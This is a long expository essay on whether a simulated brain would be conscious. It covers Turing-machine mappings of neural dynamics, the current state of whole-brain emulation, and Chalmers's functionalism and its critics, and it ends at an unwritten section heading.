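# Would a Simulated Brain Be Conscious? Functional Organisation, Information Flow and Physical Substrate

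## What it means to simulate a brain, and what the question is

A brain simulation is a computer program that calculates how the state of all or part of a brain changes from moment to moment. Its variables represent quantities such as the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane or the strength of a connection between two cells, and its rules calculate the next value of each variable from the present values of others. Today's programs cover a fly's brain in simplified form, or a mouse's cortex with much of the wiring inferred. If the physics of the brain is computable to whatever precision matters, as most researchers assume, then a classical computer could in principle track every relevant state of a human brain and reproduce how each one depends on earlier ones. Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about whether a machine running such a program would feel anything.

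### The terms

Conscious experience is what it is like, from the inside, to be in a state. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, defines it through examples such as the sting when you pinch the back of your hand, a tune hummed silently, and the feeling of thirst. Five minutes ago you knew that pomegranates are red, which is also a mental state, but there was nothing it was like to be in it. Schwitzgebel grants that there is no agreed definition in terms of measurements, components or causes and effects, but holds that shared examples are enough to make clear what the term refers to. Philosophers often call it "phenomenal consciousness" to distinguish it from being awake or self-aware.

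A system's substrate is the material it is made of. A song can be stored on vinyl or on a memory chip, and all the minds we are sure of are made of neurons. A system's functional organisation is the pattern of cause and effect among its parts, inputs and outputs, whatever the parts are made of. An old thermostat with a bending metal strip and a new one with a chip have roughly the same functional organisation, because in both, cold closes a switch that turns on a heater, and the heat opens the switch again.

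*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) distinguishes simulation from implementation. One process simulates another when someone can interpret its states as representing the other's, as a meteorologist interprets numbers in a climate model as pressure and temperature. Implementing a computation requires more, because a physical system's own causal transitions must match the computation's rules, including for states that never occur. A pocket calculator implements addition because it would give the right sum even for pairs of numbers that nobody will ever enter.

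Grain is the level of detail, in space and time, at which someone describes a system. One second of brain activity can be described as a few regions becoming more or less active, as some 86 billion neurons firing or not firing, or as a very large number of ions crossing membranes. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, argue that theories of consciousness differ mainly over which description is critical. They arrange the candidates in five levels: outward behaviour, computation, internal causal structure, the whole organism, and the organism in its surroundings. Two systems can match at the level of neurons but differ at the level of ions, so saying that they have "the same functional organisation" is incomplete unless we specify the grain.

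### What a Turing machine is

The standard model of a computer in arguments about simulated brains is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a tape, as long as the computation needs, divided into squares that each hold one symbol or a blank. A head sits over one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a fixed rule table lists what to write on the square, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next.

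A Turing machine can do useful work with very few rules. To add one to a binary number, the head starts on the rightmost digit and follows two rules. If it reads a 1, it writes 0 and moves left. If it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. Starting from 1011 (eleven), the tape changes to 1010, then 1000, then 1100 (twelve).

Turing also showed that a single machine can do the work of all the others. If this universal machine is given another machine's rule table and input on its tape, it can follow the rules step by step and produce the same result. Apart from their limited memory, ordinary computers have this property, called universality, which is why one laptop can run both a chess program and a weather model without being rewired. If some finite set of rules describes how a brain moves from one state to the next, a universal machine can follow those rules too.

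Universality guarantees the same result and, suitably encoded, the same intermediate steps. It does not guarantee the same speed or a similar physical layout. A single head moving along a tape does one small thing at a time, while a brain does billions at once. Much of the disagreement is about whether that difference matters to experience.

### Three meanings of "information flow"

Someone who says that a computer could copy a brain's information flow might mean a record, a pattern of dependence or a statistic. A little notation keeps them apart. Let x(t) be the state of all the parts of a system at step t, and u(t) the input it receives from outside. Suppose the system obeys a rule

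x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)).

The record is the list of states that actually occurred: x(0), x(1), x(2) and so on. For a brain, it might be a log of every spike in an hour.

The pattern of dependence is f. It covers what would have happened from states the system never entered, so it settles counterfactual questions about what would have changed if one part had been different. The record fixes f only at the states the system visited. A film of a brain at work contains the record without the dependence, because retouching one frame leaves the next unchanged, whereas stimulating one neuron in the living brain may well change later activity.

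Statistical measures are something else again. The best known is transfer entropy, which gauges how far the past of one signal helps to predict another signal, over and above the other signal's own past:

T(X→Y) = H(next Y | past Y) − H(next Y | past Y, past X),

where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. Neuroscientists estimate it from recordings, and many speak of the result as information flowing from X to Y. It can come apart from dependence completely. Take a neuron C that fires at random on half of all steps. Neuron A copies C one step later, neuron B copies C two steps later, and A and B have no connection. B's own past gives no clue to its next value, while A's latest value gives it away exactly, so the transfer entropy from A to B is a full bit, the most it could be. Yet if you silence A, B carries on as before. The opposite failure is just as simple. A neuron that would set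 off B, but stayed quiet throughout the recording, has a transfer entropy to B of zero.

The dispute about simulated brains is mainly about dependence, meaning how a system's activity would change under different inputs and disturbances. Hardly anyone thinks that a printed log of spikes has experiences, and a statistic calculated from neural activity depends on which activity a researcher happened to sample as well as on how the system works. Kanai and Ma's definition of implementation requires a machine to match the computation across the whole range of inputs and disturbances for which the computation is defined. Otherwise, they argue, an observer could take one recorded run, draw up a correspondence after the fact, and claim that almost anything had carried out the computation.

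### The question

Suppose a machine implements the same pattern of dependence as a particular human brain, at a stated level of detail. Does the machine have the same experience as the brain? Or does experience also require the brain's material, or a physical process that occurs in the brain but not in the machine?

Some hold that the right functional organisation is enough for consciousness. Others add that the machine must carry out the computation regardless of how an observer interprets it, that the hardware must have the right structure of physical cause and effect, or that the system must be made of living matter or have certain physical dynamics.

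People often argue that a simulated brain would not be conscious, just as a simulated hurricane does not make the computer windy. Kanai and Ma reply that this conclusion does not follow merely from the brain being simulated, and that anyone who draws it has to name the structure that the simulation lacks. They seem right about the logic, but their reply leaves the answer open. A computer that simulates an adding machine really does add, and the dispute is about whether experience is more like addition or like wind.

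Whether a simulated brain would be conscious is separate from two related questions. The first is whether the machine would behave as the brain does. A system could match the brain's behaviour while working quite differently inside. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one, because the diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. The second question is whether the machine would be the same person. A copy could run while the original is still alive, and both might have headaches, but it would remain open whether the copy is that person, a twin or someone else with the same memories. Someone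 can therefore be confident that the copy has experiences without having a view on who it is.

### How far brain emulation has got

No machine yet simulates any animal's brain in the way the question supposes. Researchers working towards this call the goal whole-brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an emulation if it matches a brain's outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at a chosen level of biological detail. They use "simulation" for a model that only needs to match the outputs, which is narrower than the usual sense of the word. Their survey covers the engineering and leaves consciousness aside.

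Simulating a brain starts with a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Researchers have had one for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, for decades. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of a female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another). In September 2026 Berg, Beckett and colleagues published a male fly's connectome, with the nerve cord still joined to the brain, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (2026). *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, 2026) reports that it has 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types, the largest whole-brain map so far. The team cut the tissue into very thin slices, photographed them with electron microscopes and used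 software to trace each cell through the stack. Even with the software, the reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour.

Maps of mammalian brains are far less complete. The largest dense map of mouse brain that Zanichelli and colleagues list covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, with roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The human counterpart covers less than a millionth of the brain, and people have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Imaging a whole human brain at a resolution of ten nanometres would produce at least two zettabytes (two billion terabytes) of data.

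A wiring diagram also leaves out most of f. It shows which cells contact each other, but little about how strongly one drives another or how that changes with use. Recordings of living brains ought to supply this information, but no laboratory has recorded more than 90% of the neurons of any animal at once with single-cell resolution. The closest attempts have recorded about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half of the worm's neurons, usually with methods too slow to detect individual spikes. The philosophical distinction between a record and a pattern of dependence also matters in the laboratory. Zanichelli and colleagues say that passive recording often cannot determine a model's parameters, however much of it there is, and they want experimenters to switch chosen neurons on or off with light and measure what changes elsewhere.

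The most impressive running models are of the fruit fly. The biologist Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the female fly's connectome into a program of about 140,000 simple neurons, each adding up its inputs, leaking some of the total away and firing at a threshold. The program uses little beyond the wiring and a guess at which synapses excite and which inhibit, but it reproduces some of the circuit activity behind feeding and grooming. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the company joined this model to a simulated body with 87 joints. Brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. The virtual fly steers towards food by taste, stops to clean its antennae when virtual dust gathers on them, and then eats.

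The account describes several shortcuts. Only a handful of simulated neurons carry commands from the brain to the body, whereas a real fly has over a thousand. The team set by hand how much a given neuron's firing turns or speeds up the fly. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs, and the simulated visual system has little effect on what the fly does. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

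A video of a virtual animal moving realistically is poor evidence that anybody has captured a brain's pattern of dependence. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) tested how much such movement should count for by building a deliberately absurd animal. They took the worm's 302-neuron connectome, wired signals from a simulated fly's body at random into the worm's sensory neurons, and trained an artificial network to translate the output of its motor neurons into forces on the fly's six legs. The hybrid walked like a fly, with realistic joint angles and coordination. All the learning took place in the translating network, and the researchers judge that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's nervous system equally well. A virtual animal may therefore move correctly without any contribution from the brain inside it. The feeding and grooming results are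 stronger evidence, because the fly model showed the relevant circuit activity before anyone gave it a body.

Simulations of mammalian brains have become larger than the wiring maps available to build them from. University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) reports a model of the whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with about 9 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. The model is much more detailed than the fly models. Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes ion flows and voltages in many separate compartments of each branching cell, in a cortex at rest. But nobody has a complete connectome of a mouse, so the builders worked from databases of cell types and connections, and the result is a model of a plausible mouse cortex rather than any particular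 mouse's. Simulations approaching the size of the human brain also exist, but they use heavily simplified neurons and serve as tests of what large clusters of processors can handle.

Models at every scale leave out a good deal. Most omit neuromodulators, the chemicals that alter how whole circuits respond. Many also lack glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), the direct electrical junctions between neurons, or the lasting changes in synapses that come with learning. Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody yet knows which of these a faithful emulation needs, and they regard the question as strictly empirical. That is surely right for neural activity and behaviour, since researchers can build models with and without glia and see which better predicts what the animal does. The same method is less useful for experience, because researchers can compare a model's voltages with a mouse's but have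 no comparable measurement of what, if anything, the model feels.

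## How a brain's information flow can be mapped onto a Turing machine

An engineer can map a brain's pattern of dependence, the rule f, onto a Turing machine by writing the brain's state on the tape as a row of symbols and giving the head instructions for turning each moment's row into the next. Each part of the brain gets one or a few squares, and the influences among the parts become steps the head carries out. The engineer does not need to know what any of the brain's activity means.

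### From brain states to symbols

The engineer first chooses how finely to describe the brain. Suppose she describes each neuron as firing (1) or silent (0) in each millisecond. She lists these values and writes a rule for each neuron that determines its next value from the neurons that connect to it and any input from the senses. She writes the list on the tape, and the machine computes the next list from it. She then reads the result using a decoding that assigns each neuron a particular square of the tape. She has to choose the decoding before the run so that she cannot adjust it to suit the results.

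Some grains are too coarse to give a rule f, which exists only if the listed values determine what comes next, or at least how likely each outcome is. If a neuron's firing also depends on how much calcium has built up inside it, and the list leaves calcium out, the same list will have different successors on different occasions. The engineer must add calcium or describe the cell more finely. She can use this test to check whether the listed values are enough to predict the next ones. Whether the description is fine enough for experience is a separate question, which Chandaria and colleagues treat as the one researchers can make progress on once they set aside what consciousness ultimately is.

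She also needs a separate rule for each neuron, because a single table of whole-brain states would be too large to write out. Three on-off neurons have only eight joint states, but the number doubles with each added neuron. For the roundworm's 302 neurons, the table would have about 8 × 10⁹⁰ rows, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

### A network of three neurons

Three neurons, A, B and C, are enough to show the whole procedure. A fires next if B or C is firing now. B fires next if A and C are both firing. C fires next if exactly one of A and B is firing, which logicians call "exclusive or" (XOR). With a dash for the next value, the rules are

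A′ = B OR C, B′ = A AND C, C′ = A XOR B.

Consciousness researchers use this trio a good deal. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, which sets out a version of integrated information theory, illustrates its ideas with an OR, an AND and an XOR gate. *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory* calls the system canonical and starts it in state 100, meaning that A is firing and the others are silent. The rules give eight transitions:

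| ABC now | B OR C | A AND C | A XOR B | ABC next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 000 |
| 001 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 101 |
| 011 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 101 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 001 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 111 |
| 110 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 110 |

A network that starts in 100 alternates between 100 and 001 forever. A record of that run, however long, would include only two of the table's rows, but the machine has to reproduce all eight.

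### One update on the tape

The obvious layout, with A, B and C on three neighbouring squares, gives wrong answers if the head updates them in turn. Starting from 110, the head computes B OR C and leaves A at 1, then computes A AND C and changes B to 0. To update C it needs A XOR B, but it has already overwritten the old value of B, so it computes 1 XOR 0 and writes 1. The tape now holds 101, whereas the network goes to 100.

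Adding buffer squares solves this problem, because the head can write new values there while the old ones are still in place. Squares 1 to 3 hold the current values of A, B and C, and squares 4 to 6 hold the new ones. The head starts on square 1. On each trip to the buffer, it reads the squares it needs, combines their values in its internal state and writes the result. When all three new values are ready, it copies them back to squares 1 to 3. Reading, writing and moving one square together count as one step.

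| Job | Head's path | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Compute new A | 1 → 4 → 1 | 6 |
| Compute new B | 1 → 5 → 1 | 8 |
| Compute new C | 1 → 6 → 1 | 10 |
| Carry new A back | 1 → 4 → 1 | 6 |
| Carry new B back | 1 → 5 → 2 | 7 |
| Carry new C back | 2 → 6 → 3 | 7 |
| Return to the start | 3 → 1 | 2 |

The cycle takes 46 steps, after which the head is back on square 1 and squares 1 to 3 hold the network's next state. The number of steps depends on the layout. A head with more internal states could read A, B and C on one pass, hold all three values in its internal state instead of in buffer squares, and write the new values on the way back. The cycle would then take six steps. But the number of internal states required generally doubles with each added neuron, so for anything like a brain the old values have to stay on the tape.

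Interfering with the tape has the same effect as interfering with the network. Without interference, the network goes from state 100 to 001. If an experimenter makes C fire just before the update, the network is in state 101 and goes to 111 instead. The equivalent change on the tape is to switch square 3 from 0 to 1 when the head is on square 1, about to begin a cycle. After 46 steps, the first three squares contain 111.

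The timing of the change matters, though. Suppose she changes square 3 after the head has computed the new A, six steps into the cycle. The new A then depends on the old value of C and the new B on the altered value, so the cycle ends in 011. No row of the table leads to 011, so the network could never have reached that state by itself. The tape matches the network for changes made between cycles, and a brain's sensory input should likewise go onto its own reserved squares at the start of a cycle.

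### Combinatorial-state automata

The philosopher Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, gives a general definition that covers both the network and the machine. A combinatorial-state automaton is a computation whose overall state is a list of components, S¹ to Sⁿ, each with a finite number of possible values. Every component has its own update rule, which may draw on the whole present list and on the inputs I¹ to Iᵏ:

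next Sⁱ = fᵢ(S¹, …, Sⁿ, I¹, …, Iᵏ).

Rules of the same kind determine the outputs. The three-neuron network is such an automaton, with three components that each take one of two values, and no inputs or outputs.

A physical system implements the automaton if we can divide the system into parts, one for each component, and match each part's physical states to its component's values so that all the transitions hold, including any that never occur in practice. Whenever the parts are in states that correspond to one list of values, this must reliably cause them to enter states that correspond to the next list. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, also requires each component to have its own physical region.

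A dial with eight positions, labelled 000 to 111, shows why separate regions matter. A mechanism turns the dial from each position to the one the table prescribes, so it goes through the right sequence from every starting point. But no part of the dial corresponds to B, so nobody can change B alone. The dial implements a finite-state automaton, a computation whose states are single labels without internal structure. Every finite combinatorial-state automaton has an equivalent finite-state automaton with the same inputs and outputs, so the combinatorial kind has no extra computing power. It is harder to implement because it requires separate parts that affect one another in specified ways. Chalmers calls the abstract pattern of those interactions causal topology, and argues that a combinatorial-state automaton captures it exactly.

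A Turing machine fits the definition too. Chalmers treats its state as a list containing the head's internal state and, for each square, a pair consisting of a symbol and a flag that shows whether the head is on that square. The update rules follow from the machine's rule table. The flagged square gets the symbol the table prescribes and passes the flag to its left or right neighbour, while all other squares keep their symbols. The head's next state depends on its present state and the symbol on the flagged square. For the 46-step machine, the list has seven components, six squares and a head, and at most one symbol changes per step.

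The network and the tape machine are both automata. The network has three components, which all update at once. The tape machine has seven, and it takes 46 steps to reproduce each update of the network.

### What the tape preserves and what it loses

Someone who looks at squares 1 to 3 only at the start of each cycle will see the same transitions as in the network, whichever state she starts from. If she changes any of these squares at those moments, they will respond as the network would to the same change. The squares also preserve which elements affect which. In the network, changing A makes no difference to the next value of A, because A′ depends only on B and C. Likewise, changing square 1 at the start of one cycle makes no difference to its value at the start of the next.

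The network's three neurons change together, but their new values reach squares 1, 2 and 3 at different times, on steps 31, 38 and 45. The engineer will also find no direct links between the parts of the machine. In a brain, a synapse joins one neuron to another, and a surgeon could cut it and leave the rest alone. On the tape, the square for B affects the square for A only through the head, so a broken head would stop all the influences at once. To imitate the surgeon's cut, the engineer has to change the rule for A. In a large simulation, she would write the wiring on the tape as data for a general-purpose program to consult, so she would probably make this change by deleting an entry. The brain's connections would then be symbols on squares, like its firing patterns.

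Energy use and spatial layout also change. A brain runs on roughly 20 watts, but a Turing machine can use any amount of power. Related cells are often close together in a brain, while the engineer can list the neurons on the tape in any order, as long as she adjusts the head's instructions to match.

Speed is lost too. If the machine simulates a brain together with its surroundings, slowing everything down preserves the order of events, and any clock in the simulated world slows by the same factor. But if the machine controlled a real body, the body would fall over before the machine computed how to balance it. The philosopher Miłkowski argues that a good theory of implementation should include timing, which is crucial in cognitive research although computability theory leaves it out. That seems right for explaining how an animal catches a ball, but it is less clear that the absolute speed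 of a process matters when everything it interacts with has slowed down as well.

### Does a serial machine implement the network?

The values that appear mid-cycle complicate the claim that the tape machine implements the network. From 010, the network goes straight to 101, but squares 1 to 3 of the tape read 110 after step 31 and 100 after step 38 before reaching 101 after step 45. According to the table, 100 should be followed by 001. When 100 appears mid-cycle, however, the next value is 101, and the value a full 46 steps later is 111. If the definition has to hold at every moment, the machine violates it.

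One could reply that only the readings at the start of a cycle count. Chalmers allows an implementation to leave some physical states without a computational meaning, but he has in mind states that the system cannot reach from its starting point, whereas mid-cycle states occur in every cycle. Still, it is hard to reject extending his allowance to mid-cycle states. Voltages in an ordinary chip pass through intermediate values between clock ticks, so a definition without any such allowance would exclude nearly every digital computer.

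A related difficulty arises with virtual memory, which many computers use. It moves a stored value between physical locations and keeps a pointer to its current one, so no single region belongs to a given component. For such cases Chalmers considers another approach, which defines implementation in two stages. The hardware strictly implements a more complicated automaton, and that automaton has a suitable mathematical relation to the simpler one. On this approach, the tape machine strictly implements the seven-component automaton, which reproduces the three-neuron network once per cycle.

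The two-stage description seems more faithful to what the machine does. The difficulty then becomes specifying which mathematical relations are suitable, since a lax enough criterion would count almost anything as an implementation. Chalmers does not object to serial machines. He describes a single demon who does the work of every neuron by updating marks on paper, one symbol per neuron, and he maintains that the brain's causal organisation is still physically present among the marks, however complicated the arrangement.

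In *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, Sprevak (2012) thinks that translations of this kind lose more than Chalmers admits. He argues that rewriting a Turing machine as a combinatorial-state automaton guarantees that the two compute the same function, but not that they do so by the same method. A Turing machine keeps its data (the tape) apart from its control (the head), and computer scientists expect different kinds of hardware to do the two jobs. In the automaton's list of components, the head is just one more entry. To get from square 1 to square 15,000, a Turing machine's head must also pass every square in between, whereas any component of the automaton can depend directly on any other. Adding labels to the list could restore these distinctions, but Sprevak points out that other kinds of computer would need different and incompatible labels.

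The translation from brain to tape is open to the same criticism. It preserves more than the brain's outward behaviour, because every listed state of every neuron appears in the right order and responds correctly to changes. But the machine moves from each state to the next differently. Neurons integrate their inputs in parallel with no shared clock, while the head fetches one value at a time. People can accept this substitution if they think experience depends on the brain's states and how those states depend on one another, but not if they think it depends on how the brain produces each transition.

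Brown (2012) raises a more basic objection to the combinatorial-state automaton in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*. Brown argues that it is not a model of computation in the usual sense, because it does not represent algorithms clearly and can perform any computation in a single step. Each update rule can depend on the whole list, and the definition does not limit how complicated the rule can be. For example, suppose an automaton has a thousand binary components, and the rule for S¹ is "become 1 if the present list, read as a binary number, is prime". The automaton tests a 300-digit number for primality in one step, and its description does not show how to carry out the test.

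The problem is worse with infinitely many components, because a rule could then specify, for every computer program, whether it eventually stops. Turing proved that no Turing machine can work this out for all programs. Chalmers agrees that the infinite case needs restrictions to prevent the rules from encoding an infinite amount of information, but he does not set them out. Brown objects that without such restrictions the automata "compute" the uncomputable. In an earlier paper, *Implementation and Indeterminacy* (2004), he also argues that the automata are too loosely related to physical implementations.

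Brown is right that calling something a combinatorial-state automaton does not show that it follows an algorithm. This objection matters less for simulated brains, because a brain has finitely many neurons, and each responds to a small fraction of the others through physical processes that researchers can study separately. The construction on the tape also breaks each rule into elementary steps of reading, writing and moving, which the definition of a combinatorial-state automaton does not do. If a rule could not be broken down this way, the engineer would discover this when she tried to write the head's instructions.

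### Continuous values and noise

Real neurons are not simply on or off. The voltage across a neuron's membrane varies smoothly, while a tape holds one of a finite set of symbols on each square and changes in discrete steps. The usual solution is to approximate. A simple model neuron has a resting voltage E, to which it leaks back at a rate set by a time constant τ. With no input, the program updates its voltage V by

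V(t + Δt) = V(t) + (Δt/τ)(E − V(t)).

If V is −60 millivolts, E is −70, τ is 20 milliseconds and the time step Δt is one millisecond, the next value is −60.5. The exact solution of the continuous equation is about −60.488. Two steps of half a millisecond give −60.494, which roughly halves the error, and shorter steps reduce it further. The engineer can also control rounding error. Sixteen binary squares can divide a range of 130 millivolts into steps of about 0.002 millivolts, which is smaller than the fluctuations caused by ion channels opening and closing at random.

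Small errors need not stay small. In a chaotic system they grow exponentially, and the time before an initial error ε reaches a size δ that matters is about

t = (1/λ) ln(δ/ε),

where λ is the rate of growth. Because of the logarithm, each extra binary digit of precision buys only the same fixed amount of extra time, (ln 2)/λ. If brain activity is chaotic, then no simulation with finite precision will follow a particular brain for long.

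Chalmers replies that the brain's own noise makes such precision irrelevant. Thinking is unlikely to depend on the tenth decimal place of a voltage when background noise constantly disturbs much larger digits. A digital simulation may depart from what the brain does, but it will do something the brain might have done if the noise had been slightly different. If this is right, the simulation could not be relied on to predict a person's next thought, but it would have the brain-like activity that the question about experience requires.

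The mapping can also include noise. Suppose each of the three neurons has an independent 1% chance of doing the opposite of what its rule requires. The network then goes from 100 to 001 with probability 0.99³, or about 97%, and otherwise ends up in a different state. The engineer can reproduce these probabilities on the tape by supplying random symbols on extra input squares. Each row of the table then lists the possible outcomes and their probabilities.

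Anyone unsatisfied with approximation can use formalisms for computing with real numbers or in continuous time. Chalmers thinks these may describe some neural processes more naturally but offer nothing fundamentally new, partly because noise prevents any physical device from reliably carrying out an exact continuous computation. *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, an online reply about the book *The Idealized Mind* (2025), accepts computational models as a way of studying the brain but finds it problematic to claim that neural systems literally perform computations. Writing a program that tracks a brain requires only that the brain can be modelled. Whether the brain itself computes matters when someone says that the brain and the machine implement the same automaton, because the brain must then fit the automaton's rules too, and a noisy, continuous brain fits them only approximately.

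### Computable in principle

The mapping assumes that the brain's rule f is computable. Chalmers argues that it is, because the brain's parts obey the known low-level laws of physics, which appear to be computable. The physicist Roger Penrose has speculated that quantum gravity involves uncomputable processes and that these affect thought, but Chalmers finds no evidence for such processes in current physics.

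Penrose and the philosopher John Lucas have also used Gödel's theorem to argue that human thought cannot be a computation. The theorem shows that any consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unproved, and they say that humans can see that these statements are true. Chalmers replies that we would first have to be able to tell whether an arbitrary formal system is consistent, and we have no reason to think that we can. This reply seems sufficient, because someone who confidently "sees" the truth of a system's Gödel sentence is mistaken if the system contains a hidden contradiction.

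The length of the tape is not a serious problem either. Any real machine has limited memory, but Petersson (2008) considers it natural to assume that the brain's memory is finite too, and notes that a finite-state machine behaves like a Turing machine until it runs out of memory.

A single-tape Turing machine would simulate a brain extremely slowly. The human brain is commonly estimated to have about 100 trillion synapses. If each neuron has one square on the tape, the head may have to move tens of billions of squares to consult one synapse. One update of the whole brain would then take about 10²⁵ steps, and simulating one second of brain activity, at a thousand updates per second, would take about 10²⁸. At a billion steps per second, this would take about 300 billion years, more than twenty times the age of the universe.

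An ordinary computer doesn't have to step along a tape, because it can fetch any memory location directly. It still has to perform around 10¹⁷ synaptic updates per second of brain time. The largest supercomputers perform more arithmetic operations than that in a second, although moving the data is harder than doing the arithmetic. Simulating the brain in finer detail would multiply the number of operations. Even on a single-tape machine, the number of steps grows at a manageable rate with the size of the brain. Doubling the number of neurons, with the same number of connections each, roughly quadruples the number of steps.

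Quantum effects could make the growth much worse. To describe n two-state quantum parts that are entangled (so that no part has a complete state of its own), a classical machine may need 2ⁿ numbers, called amplitudes, one for each joint configuration. Fifty parts require about 10¹⁵ amplitudes, or 18 petabytes at 16 bytes each, and three hundred require about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The machine can save memory by working out contributions to the answer one at a time, but then the running time grows exponentially instead. The result is still computable, so this growth does not support Penrose's speculation, but it can put the calculation out of reach of any classical computer that anyone could build.

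The tape would also no longer have one square for each part of the brain, because each amplitude belongs to a configuration of the whole system, and an operation on a single part can change every amplitude on the tape. Under standard assumptions, experiments on entangled particles also rule out any model in which each part has definite values of its own and nothing influences distant parts faster than light. A Turing machine can still reproduce the statistics, because its head can carry information between any two squares before the next simulated moment begins, but the simulation then loses the local pattern of influence that the physical parts had.

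Simulating a brain probably would not require any of this. All chemistry is quantum mechanical, but an engineer can usually summarise the results in classical terms, such as the probability that an ion channel opens at a given voltage. Interactions with warm, wet surroundings tend to destroy entanglement very quickly, so most researchers doubt that it lasts long enough, across enough of the brain, to affect which neurons fire. If entanglement did affect firing, a quantum computer could in principle run the updates without the exponential growth in computing resources, although a Turing machine could compute anything the quantum computer can, given enough time and tape.

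## The view that functional organisation is enough

Suppose the mapping succeeds, and a machine has the same pattern of dependence as a particular human brain. Functionalists about consciousness hold that the machine then has the same experiences as the brain, whatever it is made of. Chalmers defends this view in detail. He asks which properties of a system depend only on its organisation, then uses two thought experiments about replacing neurons with chips to argue that experience is one of them.

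### Properties that survive a change of material

A system's causal topology is the pattern in which its parts interact. You can move the system, stretch it, swap a small part for another that does the same local job, or replace a mechanical link with an electrical one without changing this pattern. Chalmers calls a property an organisational invariant if it survives every change that preserves the causal topology.

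Most properties are not invariants. An aeroplane on the ground is not flying, even if all its parts interact as they did in the air. A digestive system replaced bit by bit with metal parts that kept the same causal pattern would eventually stop breaking down food. Flying depends on height and digestion on chemistry, neither of which is part of causal topology.

Chalmers thinks minds are different. He defines states such as belief and perception by what they do. The belief that it is raining, for instance, is roughly the state that rain tends to cause and that makes people who want to stay dry pick up an umbrella. Anything with the same causal topology will have the same beliefs, provided its surroundings are suitable. Experience is harder, because what makes a state a pain seems to be how it feels, and a feeling is not obviously a causal role. Chalmers therefore needs a separate argument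 that experience is an invariant. If he has one, the rest follows quickly:

1. Systems with the same causal topology have the same experiences.
2. A combinatorial-state automaton can specify the causal topology of any system whose parts each have finitely many relevant states.
3. So for any conscious brain there is an automaton such that everything that implements it, and is in the corresponding state, has that brain's experiences.

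The conclusion is a version of what Chalmers calls computational sufficiency. The argument's second premise is fairly secure if noise makes infinite precision irrelevant to the brain, so most of the dispute is about the first.

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, states this view as a principle of organisational invariance. If a system is conscious, any other system with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough grain and in a corresponding state, has experiences of exactly the same quality. The states must correspond because a sleeping twin might share your organisation but not your experiences. The grain must be fine enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do, and Chalmers expects the level of neurons to suffice for the brain. The principle rests on the substantial assumption that no aspect of experience depends on details too small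 to affect behaviour. If one did, two systems could match at this grain and still have different experiences.

Chalmers intends the principle as a law of nature. He grants that we can conceive of a silicon copy of a brain having no experience, just as we can conceive of a universe without relativity, but he denies that such a copy could exist in our universe. His functionalism is therefore compatible with his view that experience is something over and above the physical facts.

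### Hurricanes, planets and furnaces

Chalmers uses the distinction between organisational invariants and other properties to answer the objection that a simulated mind is no more a mind than a simulated hurricane is wet. A running simulation is a physical system in which voltages affect one another much as neurons do. If it is designed correctly, it shares the causal topology of the system it models, so it really has that system's organisational invariants and only simulates its other properties. A simulated hurricane is not a hurricane because being one requires wind and water, but a simulated mind is a mind if having a mind requires only the right causal topology.

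Harnad (2012), in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, agrees that a computer can model almost any causal system well enough to explain how it works, but denies that this gives the computer the system's causal structure. A computer simulating the solar system has the causal structure of circuits executing instructions, and nothing in it orbits or exerts the sun's pull. It matches the planets only formally, because people can interpret its symbols as positions and masses. The equation x² + y² = r² likewise describes a circle without being round. Unlike a synthetic heart, a simulated one does not pump blood.

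Harnad thinks that if feelings were as visible as planets, we would treat simulated minds as we treat simulated planets. Anyone can check that nothing in the computer is in orbit, but only the one who feels can tell whether a feeling is there.

Chalmers can accept all of Harnad's examples, since orbiting, pumping and heating are not organisational invariants. They disagree about whether the computer and the brain share anything more than a description. Chalmers seems to be right that they do. If someone changes the tape square for neuron C at the start of a cycle, the other squares respond as the neurons would, whether or not anybody interprets them. But this shared pattern of dependence does not show that feeling depends on the pattern alone. Harnad suggests that feeling may be a dynamical property, like heat, which a system has only if the right physical processes occur in it. He allows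 that an artificial system made of different material from the brain might have suitable processes of its own.

### Block's nation

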